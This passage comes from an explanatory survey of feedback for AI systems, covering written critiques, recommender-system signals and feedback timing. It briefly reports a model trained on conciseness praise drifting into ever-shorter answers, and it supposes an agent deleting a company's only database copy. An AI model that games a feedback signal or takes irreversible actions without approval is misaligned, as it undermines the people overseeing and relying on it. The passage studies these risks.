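|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Giving a remark took 11.3 percent less time than making a comparison, including typing time, because the person watched only one attempt and didn't have to choose between closely matched ones. So a remark can carry more information per minute as well as per message. But the study was small, and a text task might give a different result if reading a second answer is quicker than writing about the first. The researchers also designed the system around three features they expected people to mention: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. It can handle remarks about only one feature at a time, and only about objects included in its training.

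### How critiques go wrong

Real remarks are often vaguer than "move farther from the stove". Hirota and colleagues give the example of "Be careful around that stove", which could mean moving slower, higher or farther away. The robot learns from this remark that something about the stove matters, but if it considers the three meanings equally likely, it still has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty about what to change.

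Vague remarks can still be useful for training. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write some critiques in the style of a professional reviewer and others in the style of an ordinary user, with lines such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". Under the same settings, training on the reviewer-style critiques raised accuracy in mathematics from 27.0 to 35.3 percent, and training on the user-style ones raised it to 32.8 percent. The second figure probably overstates the value of real users' remarks, because GPT-5-nano may have understood the answers better than a user would, even when writing in a casual tone.

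A system can also apply a remark too widely. The tenant had one landlord in mind when she wrote that first letters should "never" contain legal threats. Her rule is sensible when a deposit is a week late, but it would be bad advice if the letter had to give formal notice of a claim. The mushroom study suggests that a system should estimate how far ahead the speaker was thinking, though people who phrase a passing complaint as a general rule will mislead it.

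Training can exaggerate the effect of a remark even when the critic meant it. When Luo and colleagues included praise for conciseness among the favourable critiques, the model wrote shorter answers, earned more praise for being concise, and then wrote even shorter ones. Training was unstable until they removed every critique that mentioned length.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) found that an image model can learn a critic's habits along with its corrections. When the image model missed part of a request, a critic model rewrote the request more clearly, and the image model trained on the result. In 59 to 74 percent of its rewrites, the usual critic also added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned. With a critic that favoured sunsets, the share of images with a sunset rose from 2.2 percent to over 80 percent under two existing training methods. A method designed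 to pass on only the correction almost entirely avoided this. The same risk applies to any critique that arrives as a rewrite, including one by a person, because the rewrite mixes the correction with the writer's habits.

Critiques may also give the wrong reason. Someone can dislike an answer within a second, then look for a fault to justify the low mark. If a labeller dislikes a summary's tone but writes that it omits a date, the system will add the date and keep the tone. Asking for a reason every time makes this more likely, because people who don't have one must come up with one. The experiments with model critics can't show how often people do this. Scheurer and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because training on annotators' stated reasons did produce better summaries. But fixing any real fault improves a summary, even if that fault wasn't what bothered the annotator.

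A developer could check whether a critique gives the reviewer's main reason by fixing only the fault it names and showing her the new version without saying what changed. If she dislikes it just as much, her stated reason wasn't the main one. Asking for the critique before the score might also help. Luo and colleagues used that order with GPT-5-nano.

The last problem is that critiques take time to write. The tenant's 35-word critique takes about 50 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, or 14 seconds to say at 150. That is reasonable for a letter she needs today. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their dataset and evaluations, which covered roughly 6,400 posts, or about $6 a post. For that, annotators wrote a critique and an ideal summary, and compared two other summaries.

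Training now uses far more feedback than this. In the main mathematics experiment by Luo and colleagues, each round of the second stage needed new critiques of 8,192 answers. One person would need about 120 hours to type that many critiques of the tenant's length, not counting reading time. Using a model as the critic removes the typing, but the person then has to make sure that the model's critiques contain the objections she would make.

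## Clicks, buttons, surveys and text prompts in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and films that people see, collect most of their feedback without asking for it. Someone scrolling through a feed sends a signal each time she watches, skips, likes or replies. She may occasionally press "not interested", answer a one-question survey or, on a few platforms, type a request. All these channels carry information about the same person to the same system, so researchers can see what happens when the signals conflict.

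### From clicks to a ranking

Platforms train models on past behaviour to predict how likely each person is to interact with each item, and in what way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the usual formula for combining these predictions:

score(u, i) = Σ wₖ · fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, fₖ is usually the predicted chance of one kind of interaction, and wₖ is its weight. Platforms mostly choose the weights through A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to different groups of users.

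In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

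| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights of 1 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's recipe | 10% | 0.5% | 0.24 |
| An infuriating political claim | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |

The user is ten times as likely to like the recipe, but the political claim ranks first. The formula counts her reply in the claim's favour even if she writes it to object.

Engagement ranking keeps people on the platform. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Twitter, where a group of users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

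More click data makes a system better at predicting clicks, but it shows what a person would endorse only to the extent that she clicks on things she endorses. If she regularly opens posts that annoy her, more data will strengthen the system's prediction that she'll open the next one. The mismatch between what she clicks on and what she endorses doesn't average out over thousands of clicks, just as labelers' shared preference for long answers doesn't average out over thousands of labels.

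People also have other reasons for what they do on a platform. In interviews by El Malki and colleagues, one Bluesky user said that a like or a reply means something different to other people than "I want to see this more". Another sometimes lingered on posts without being very interested in them. A third felt that academics who didn't follow certain colleagues were being bad members of the community.

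### Engagement against stated preferences

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its content and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

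The chronological tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much each answer varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
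| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm, so engagement contains some information about what people want. But the preference was tiny, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm increased time on the platform. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological selection.

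The researchers then built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets the participant most wanted to see, out of about twenty. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the participant's own side did not increase.

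Stated preferences aren't a perfect measure of what people want either. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. That probably doesn't explain this result, since participants trying to look open-minded would have asked for more tweets from the other side. The small pool of tweets is a bigger limitation. Engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so participants may have had few civil posts by political opponents to choose from.

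In a study of X in autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model identified in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts by accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

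Some kinds of engagement matched people's values much better than others:

| What users did with a post | Correlation with values, Democrats | Correlation with values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked it | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies are almost no evidence of what someone values, whereas reposts are reasonable evidence. Yet X can weight replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting creates a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and then see more of them. They haven't tested whether the loop causes the mismatch, and their data on replies is limited, since only about 7 percent of the 961 engagements they recorded were replies.

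If the pattern holds, a platform could improve its ranking without collecting any new feedback, by weighting likes, reposts and replies according to how much each reveals about what people want. This would extend the reasoning of Ghosal and colleagues, who recommended estimating a separate rationality coefficient for each channel.

Platforms also survey some users about how interested they are in a particular post, train a model to predict how others would answer, and add its predictions to the ranking. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that this can improve user retention. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

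### Buttons for unwanted recommendations

A button press is deliberate, so it should be better evidence of what a user wants than a click. For its 2022 audit of YouTube, *Does this button work?*, Mozilla recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. In four of these, the button sent YouTube a message that differed by group, such as "dislike" or "not interested", and in a placebo group it sent nothing.

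Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones a volunteer had rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the similarity. The placebo group showed what YouTube would have recommended without the feedback, so comparing the other groups with it gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each message prevented.

The most effective option, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented 11 percent. One volunteer removed a video from her watch history about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, but similar medical horror stories were still appearing three months later.

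YouTube replied that the study didn't take account of how its systems work, according to The Independent's *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. The company said its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. This is a fair objection to part of the measure, because a user who blocks one channel hasn't asked YouTube to hide similar videos from other channels. But it also means YouTube offered no button for someone who did want to avoid a topic.

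Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got very different results with simulated users in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on a topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then used a single control up to 40 times. The table compares the two studies.

| Control | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
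|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's study and first in the study with simulated users. The percentages measure different things, and the second column rests on only 50 recommendations for each control and topic, but the gap is too large to ignore. Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, while the simulated users pressed the button repeatedly on the same topic and watched nothing in between.

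### Too little information or too little weight

A button can fail because a press carries too little information. Someone who presses "not interested" on the cookie-dough video may dislike medical stories, the presenter or sensational titles, or may have seen the video already. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) saw this happen when they gave ten people simple preference buttons for a Bluesky feed. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred a dislike of art and design. Eight of the ten reacted to at least one post for a reason other than its topic.

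Repeated presses can remove this ambiguity, because after 40 presses on different videos about antitheism, the topic is the most obvious thing the videos have in common. "Don't recommend channel" specifies a channel precisely, but not a topic. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it almost completely removed the blocked channels, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up 16 to 24 percent of the homepage.

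The other possibility is that the system interprets the message correctly but gives it little weight. The clearest evidence comes from the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video. "Not interested" had no significant effect on them, although the same messages nearly cleared the topic from the simulated users' homepages. A lack of information can't explain that difference. YouTube may have had a good reason to ignore the messages there, because the playing video was itself about the unwanted topic.

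TikTok appears to give its button more weight. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, built automated accounts that watched videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history into new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could give different feedback. In a first test with cooking, the topic's share of the next 200 videos depended on what the account did:

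| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The third group watched the videos before rejecting them, so the button outweighed the positive signal from watching. In 10 of the full experiment's 15 runs, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did.

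Some of the accounts later began watching videos on the topic again. The topic returned to a significant extent in 11 of 15 runs where the account had skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 where it had pressed "not interested". For cooking, this may be what the user wants, because tastes change. For sports betting, someone trying to quit may watch a few videos in a weak moment, and the viewing alone isn't enough to determine whether she has changed her mind. Unlike the accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' study, real users also have several interests and don't reject every video on a topic.

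Both causes seem to be at work on YouTube. Its homepage responded strongly when the presses were consistent, so the ambiguity of a single press may explain much of Mozilla's 11 percent. But a system that interpreted every press correctly and gave each one a small weight could produce the same pattern. An experiment could separate the two causes by letting some users attach a reason to a single press. If the reason made the press much more effective, the button alone had conveyed too little information.

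Many people never use these buttons. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, about 44 percent didn't know that YouTube had a "not interested" button. TikTok puts its version in the share menu or behind a long press.

### Typed requests

Typing lets a person say which aspect of a video she objects to, and ask for things she hasn't seen yet. Large platforms began to offer this in late 2025. YouTube started testing a feed that people shape by typing a prompt. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics its system predicts a person likes in Reels, its short videos, and lets her type in topics to see more or less of. In early 2026, Threads introduced "Dear Algo". A user starts a public post with those words and writes what she wants to see more or less of, and her feed changes for three days.

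A three-day limit suits an interest in a football tournament but not a lasting wish to avoid posts about gambling. Making the request public may also put people off. One participant in El Malki and colleagues' study wanted to see less about a political conflict to protect their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down even in private, because other people had to live through the conflict.

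In 2023, Sanner and colleagues found that when a system had little information about each person, a language model using people's written descriptions of their tastes was competitive with standard recommendation methods using their item ratings. Language models have improved greatly since then, but running one on every item for every request is still too expensive for a platform with billions of items.

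CTRL-Rec is designed to avoid that cost. It treats the request, r, as one more signal in the ranking formula:

new score = usual score + w · v(u, i, r)

The function v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given her request, and w sets how much the request counts. To train the system, Carroll and colleagues had a language model write requests that film viewers might make and another language model score how well particular films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the language model's score.

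The system can prepare the films' numbers in advance, so it only has to process one sentence for each new request. A request can be a passing wish or a standing rule such as "Never recommend me war movies". Asked for "Movies with a green ogre", the system put two Shrek films at the top, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and another eight using the same filters plus typed requests. They rated each version on a seven-point scale.

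| Measure | Filters and requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort (difference not significant) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" (difference not significant) | 16% | 14% |

People clearly found it easier to say what they wanted. The evidence that they got better films is weaker, since they marked about the same share of films as interesting. The researchers also set the weight on requests to 0.995, so past ratings apparently had very little influence while a request was active. The study therefore can't show how a platform should balance a request against years of behaviour. Letterboxd users are also film enthusiasts, who may be unusually good at describing films.

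### Buttons, rules and sentences side by side

Goyal and colleagues compared several kinds of control in one system. In the first study, seven people built feeds with keyword and author rules. They used filters for things they were certain about and adjustable weights for things they wanted more or less of. Keywords often failed to capture what they meant. One participant who wanted less political content couldn't find words that covered it and settled for lowering the priority of certain authors.

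The second study gave ten people three versions of the system in turn. The first had only buttons on each post. The next added keyword filters, typed requests and a visible list of the preferences the system had stored. The fullest version also matched topics by meaning, explained why posts appeared, and labelled each post's topics so that people could choose which ones they were reacting to. A language model turned typed requests into rules for the person to approve, but it didn't rank the posts.

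Typed requests were converted into rules, which limited what the requests could do. One participant asked for academic papers and got a filter for the word "academic", which few papers contain. Another excluded a dietary term by keyword, which emptied the feed, and matching the term by meaning instead brought the posts back.

The topic labels solved much of the problem with the buttons. On a post about both Elon Musk and podcasts, a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other in one or two clicks, without having to think of any words. When all the controls were available, nine of the ten participants still used the simple buttons and only four typed a request.

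Four participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, mainly because they couldn't tell whether that version had interpreted their input correctly. Eight said they trusted how the buttons-only version interpreted their input, compared with six for the middle version and nine for the fullest. The middle version showed people the rules they had made but not how those rules changed the feed. These numbers are small, and everyone tried the simplest version first, so experience may have affected the later ratings.

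El Malki and colleagues tested typed requests over a longer period. Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, built 36 feeds with Bonsai and used them for a median of 11 days. A language model scored each post against their instructions. Other people who checked a sample of posts judged 70 percent relevant and said 7 percent should have been excluded.

Participants could ask for things that no keyword would capture, such as posts about making video games rather than playing them. But some wishes were hard to put into words. One person failed to describe posts that announced a tool's existence but weren't quite advertisements. Another struggled to describe their sense of humour. A third compared the problem to a judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it.

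Some participants wanted to give the system examples of posts they liked and disliked instead. Combining examples with a written prompt would let people state their reasons and also show preferences they can recognise but not describe, and it would save some of the effort of rewriting prompts. Only four of the fifteen participants put significant work into improving their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first version was good enough, and six either gave up on their first feed or replaced it.

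Other wishes were easy to state, but the system couldn't act on them. Six of Goyal and colleagues' ten participants wanted more variety or balance, and one liked the idea of a feed that ignored their preferences about 10 percent of the time. None of the controls could do this, because each acted on individual kinds of content and variety depends on the whole list. CTRL-Rec also can't follow a request for half of one type of film and half of another, because it scores each film separately.

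One Bonsai user asked for more posts from people in their local area. The request was clear, but the system had no data on where accounts or posts came from. It still built a feed, but the feed was full of strangers and the user found it a bit overwhelming.

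## How the timing of feedback affects learning

The owner of the coffee-carrying robot can give it the same advice before it starts learning, while it is learning, or weeks after it has acted. How much the advice helps depends on when the robot receives it.

### Labels before and during learning

Suppose the owner demonstrates the carry twenty times without a mistake, and the robot learns to copy her. On its first attempt, the arm drifts three centimetres towards the laptop. None of her demonstrations included that position, so the robot has no example of how to get back. Its next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

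*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bounds on how much worse a robot can do than the expert it imitates. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the robot chooses differently from the expert at any one step. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1. If the robot learns only from the expert's own attempts, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. This is because it has a roughly Tε chance of making a mistake, and after one mistake it may not recover for up to T steps.

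Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot copies some demonstrations, then tries the task itself. The expert labels each state the robot reached with the action she would have taken there. The robot adds these labels to its data, retrains on everything, and tries again. If the robot errs at rate ε on the states it reaches itself, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table uses ε = 0.001.

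| Steps in the task | Copying only: T²ε | Labels on the robot's own states, u = 1 | Labels on the robot's own states, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 2 |

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first bound but only doubles the others. The first bound is a worst case, but not a far-fetched one, since a robot that never recovered from its first mistake would waste about 4.9 of 100 steps on average. If mistakes are that hard to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the labels no longer improve the bound.

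The comparison favors DAgger more than it appears to. In the copying column, ε is the error rate on states the expert visits, but in the DAgger column it is the error rate on states the robot reaches, where a rate of one in a thousand may be harder to achieve.

### Whether copying has to fall behind

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying an expert can avoid this growth. It analyses the training objective that most developers already use, which maximises the log probability of the expert's actions.

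Their argument looks at whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the robot first disagrees with the expert, both of them pass through the same states. The chance that the robot ever disagrees is therefore the same on the expert's runs, where it trained, as on its own. If that chance is p and the most reward that anyone can earn in one attempt is R, the robot loses at most R × p on average. The number of demonstrations limits p, whatever the length of the task:

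expected loss ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

Here M is the number of policies the robot considers, n is the number of demonstrations, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a successful carry, 848 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether the carry has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, the rate that made DAgger attractive.

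This is consistent with the older bound because Ross and colleagues calculate the damage from a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues calculate the damage that remains after a given number of demonstrations.

The result assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a robot that can represent her policy exactly and uses one policy for every step. Under those conditions, no interactive method can improve on copying in every case. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss didn't grow with the length of the task, but it did in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

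Foster and colleagues also describe problems where interaction still works better than copying. For example, an expert's opening move may be intricate, but mistakes in it may be easy to recover from. A copying robot has to master that move, while a robot with interactive labels can get it wrong and learn the recovery. Error can also grow with task length again when the robot can't represent the expert's policy exactly.

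Robot arms are a harder case because their movements vary continuously, so the robot's copy of the expert's movement is always slightly off, starting from the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the errors of a simple, smooth copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even on a system that settles by itself after a small disturbance. Their proof uses two possible systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations, and a response that steadies one destabilises the other.

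Some remedies need no further help from the expert. The robot can predict several movements at once, as Xiaomi's model does, or learn from demonstrations varied enough to cover the states around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both methods. The exponential growth is a worst case. For example, the walker in the tests by Foster and colleagues also had continuous movements, but its losses stayed flat.

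### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

In that analysis, a demonstration of 1,000 steps counts the same as one of ten. The expert's effort depends more on how many steps she labels, and Li and Zhang (2024) show in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that interaction can outperform learning from demonstrations when researchers count labeled steps instead. In their method, the robot makes an attempt, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert what she would do there, and immediately updates its policy.

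Ignoring constants, this has a better guarantee than copying when:

C < R / μ

C is the expert effort required for one interactive label, measured in demonstrated steps, and μ is essentially the u of the DAgger bound. Suppose an attempt can earn 100 points and a mistake loses at most 5 if the expert then takes over. Interaction is more efficient than demonstration as long as a label takes less effort than 20 demonstrated steps. If one mistake can lose all 100 points, interaction has no advantage, because a label always takes at least as much effort as one demonstrated step.

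In four simulated tasks of 1,000 steps each, the interactive method matched or beat copying on several with half as many labels, though it gained less on the two easier tasks. The experts were neural networks, which can label isolated moments without extra effort. A person may have to work out what is going on each time, which would raise C. Li and Zhang note that correcting a short stretch may be less work for a person than labeling each state in it separately.

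Part of the gain comes from updating after every label. If the expert labels a whole attempt before the robot learns anything, most of her labels go to a policy that the first few could have improved. Li and Zhang treat this as a form of delayed feedback, which in their analysis can multiply the number of labels needed by the length of the task.

### What delay costs

In problems with delay, theorists total up regret over the whole time that the system is learning:

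regret = reward from always making the best single choice − reward earned

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds a limited amount of regret in stochastic problems, where the average reward of each choice stays fixed, but multiplies the regret in adversarial problems, where rewards can change in any way, even to the system's disadvantage.

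Suppose the robot chooses between two routes for each carry, and its owner's verdicts arrive ten carries late. The robot spills coffee on 10 percent of carries by one route and 30 percent by the other. A late verdict is as useful as a prompt one, because the routes haven't changed. The delay causes at most about ten extra carries on the bad route, or about two extra spills, whether the robot makes a thousand carries or a million.

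Now suppose someone rearranges the desk after every eleventh carry, so that either route may become the better one. The verdict on the first carry with a new layout arrives only after the eleventh, just before the layout changes, so the robot makes all 11 choices without any feedback on that layout. In effect, the 1,100 carries become 100 decisions that each count 11 times as much. If regret normally grows as the square root of the number of decisions, it is about √1,100 ≈ 33 without the delay and 11 × √100 = 110 with it.

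Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether multiplication was unavoidable when the robot sees only the result of the route it took. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) gives a milder answer for that case. With K choices, a delay of d rounds and n rounds in total, regret grows roughly as:

√((K + d) · n)

Regret grows with the square root of the sum of the number of options and the feedback delay. With two options and a delay of ten rounds, regret is about 2.4 times what it would be without the delay. With 200 options, the same delay raises regret by only 2.5 percent, because trying 200 options one at a time is already slow.

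According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the regret added by delay in a stochastic problem depends on how many verdicts are missing at once and not on how long the system runs, whereas in an adversarial problem it keeps growing as the system runs.

Most people's wishes change, though not in order to defeat the system. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) points out that if conditions change about as fast as feedback arrives, each observation is obsolete by the time the system receives it, and learning becomes impossible. For example, a monthly survey can't help a news feed adjust to a story that lasts a week. The paper shows that an early signal can make learning possible again, provided that the relation between the signal and the eventual outcome stays the same.

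### Outcomes that take two months

Spotify faces this problem when it recommends new podcasts. A click arrives at once but is weak evidence of whether someone will keep listening. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) defines success as the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. For a typical show, this was 3.4 days. Measuring success this way takes two months, and by then the show is no longer new.

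The system predicts how often listeners will return to a show before the full outcome is known. It learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. For a new show, it starts from the average pattern and revises its prediction every day. About ten days of data explained over half the variation in how often an individual listener came back. For a show's average across many listeners, eight days explained half the variation and a month explained 95 percent.

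The researchers then tested four versions of the system by replaying recorded listening to 200 shows over 180 simulated days. Every version recommended shows in the same way, including some for which its predictions were uncertain, so only the feedback differed.

| What the system learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The full outcome, once it was known | Poor, with no information at all for the first two months |
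| Whether the listener returned on the second day | Good for about a month, then stuck on mediocre shows |
| All listening so far, updated daily | Much better than either of those |
| The full outcome, known immediately | Best, but impossible in practice |

Second-day listening is quick to measure but only loosely related to the goal of long-term listening. Suppose 60 percent of one show's listeners return on the second day but soon lose interest, while 40 percent of another's return and stay for weeks. A system that measures only second-day listening will rank the first show higher, no matter how much data it collects.

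In a longer paper with the same main title, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) define the "value of progressive feedback" as the information (in the sense of information gain) that partial listening records give about the eventual outcomes. When this value is zero, their bound on regret is the ordinary one for delayed feedback, and the bound falls as the value rises. They report large benefits in a live test, and Spotify now uses the idea as a core part of its recommender.

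The prediction depends on new shows behaving like old ones. The researchers trained the model on shows released in late 2021 and tested it on shows from early 2022, so the test gives little evidence of how it performs when listening habits shift. Return visits, like clicks, also don't show that a listener endorses what she hears.

### Feedback on an earlier model's answers

A comparison between two answers can go out of date even if the labeller gave it within a minute. Suppose labellers spend a month comparing answers that contain obvious factual errors. Training removes most of those errors, and the new model's faults are subtler. The old labels are still correct, but they concern errors that the new model rarely makes, just as demonstrations for a robot arm are less useful once the arm drifts into positions they don't cover.

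Developers can collect new labels on the current model's answers, called on-policy data, or use answers that the current model didn't write, called off-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers trained each model in two rounds, trying every combination of the two kinds of data, and found that neither kind was always better. They propose that off-policy answers work better early, when the model is first learning the preferences, and that on-policy answers work better later, when it is refining them.

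One plausible reason is that a weak model's answers are all poor in similar ways, so choosing between them teaches it little, as Shaikh and colleagues found with writing style.

Staleness matters more for agents, because every action changes what the agent sees next. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix real software problems, using a larger model as the teacher. In their version of DAgger, either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, takes each turn, and the student's share of turns rises during training. The teacher labels every turn with what it would have done. The table shows the share of 466 problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

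| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's own successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation: the student's runs, graded by the teacher | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| The student starts each run and the teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger: turns mixed throughout | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Current agents are far stronger than either student, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores. Copying had already taught the smaller student to submit a solution almost every time, up from about half the time, but it lacked practice in the situations that its own mistakes created. As copying continued, the student's choices on its own runs moved closer to the teacher's, then further away again. On a sample of 100 problems, the copying student's success rate peaked at 20 percent and then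 fell to 19, while the DAgger student reached 26.

On-policy distillation, which trains only on the student's own runs, worked poorly at first. After about 3,000 training examples, it solved 13 percent of the sample, while DAgger solved 20 percent. Li and colleagues explain that an untrained student often goes wrong before it reaches anything worth labelling. The 2025 study of comparisons similarly found that outside examples were more useful early and the model's own behaviour was more useful later.

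The teacher labelled every turn, which few people would do for a long coding session. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a method closer to a human takeover. The student works alone until a random turn, then the expert continues from there. This loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the expert determines the states after the switch. The similar method in the table's fourth row still did better than copying.

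### Judging late and acting in time

Late feedback can take account of what happened, as Spotify's two-month measure does. For example, the tenant who wrote to her landlord can judge the letter's tone before she sends it, but she can't judge whether it worked until he replies. Late feedback also gives people time to think and to discuss their judgements.

But a late verdict can only improve the next attempt, so delay matters more when a mistake does more damage. In the earlier example, verdicts that arrived ten carries late caused at most two extra spills. That is minor if a spill means wiping the desk, but not if each spill destroys a laptop. Delay does little harm in the theory because the theory caps the loss from any one choice and assumes that the damage is undone before the next.

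DAgger and its successors also rely on the expert being able to recover from the agent's mistakes. Li and Zhang illustrate this with an agent walking along the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step is fatal. Sometimes the agent slips onto a safe slope instead, and a wrong step there takes it to a rest area, where it stays unless it has learned the way out.

An agent that only copies demonstrations never learns to leave the rest area because the expert never goes there, while one that relies on labels for its own attempts keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. The best approach used demonstrations to teach the agent about the edge, then a few labels to teach it the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, 800 demonstrated steps were enough for an agent using both methods to learn much faster than with either alone.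 With 200 steps, the agent still had to explore the edge first.

The simulated agent can start over after every fall, but a company can't restore a database after its agent deletes the only copy. People must therefore judge irreversible actions in advance, either by using demonstrations and rules or by having the agent stop and wait for approval.

Waiting also gives the person time to consider the decision properly, but it delays the work. The delay may be modest if the agent waits only before actions it can't undo, since Anthropic found that such actions were rare on its platform. However, the agent then has to recognise those actions in advance, and some of them look routine. Overwriting a file, for example, can't be undone unless a backup exists.

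## Recognising feedback about a goal the system cannot represent

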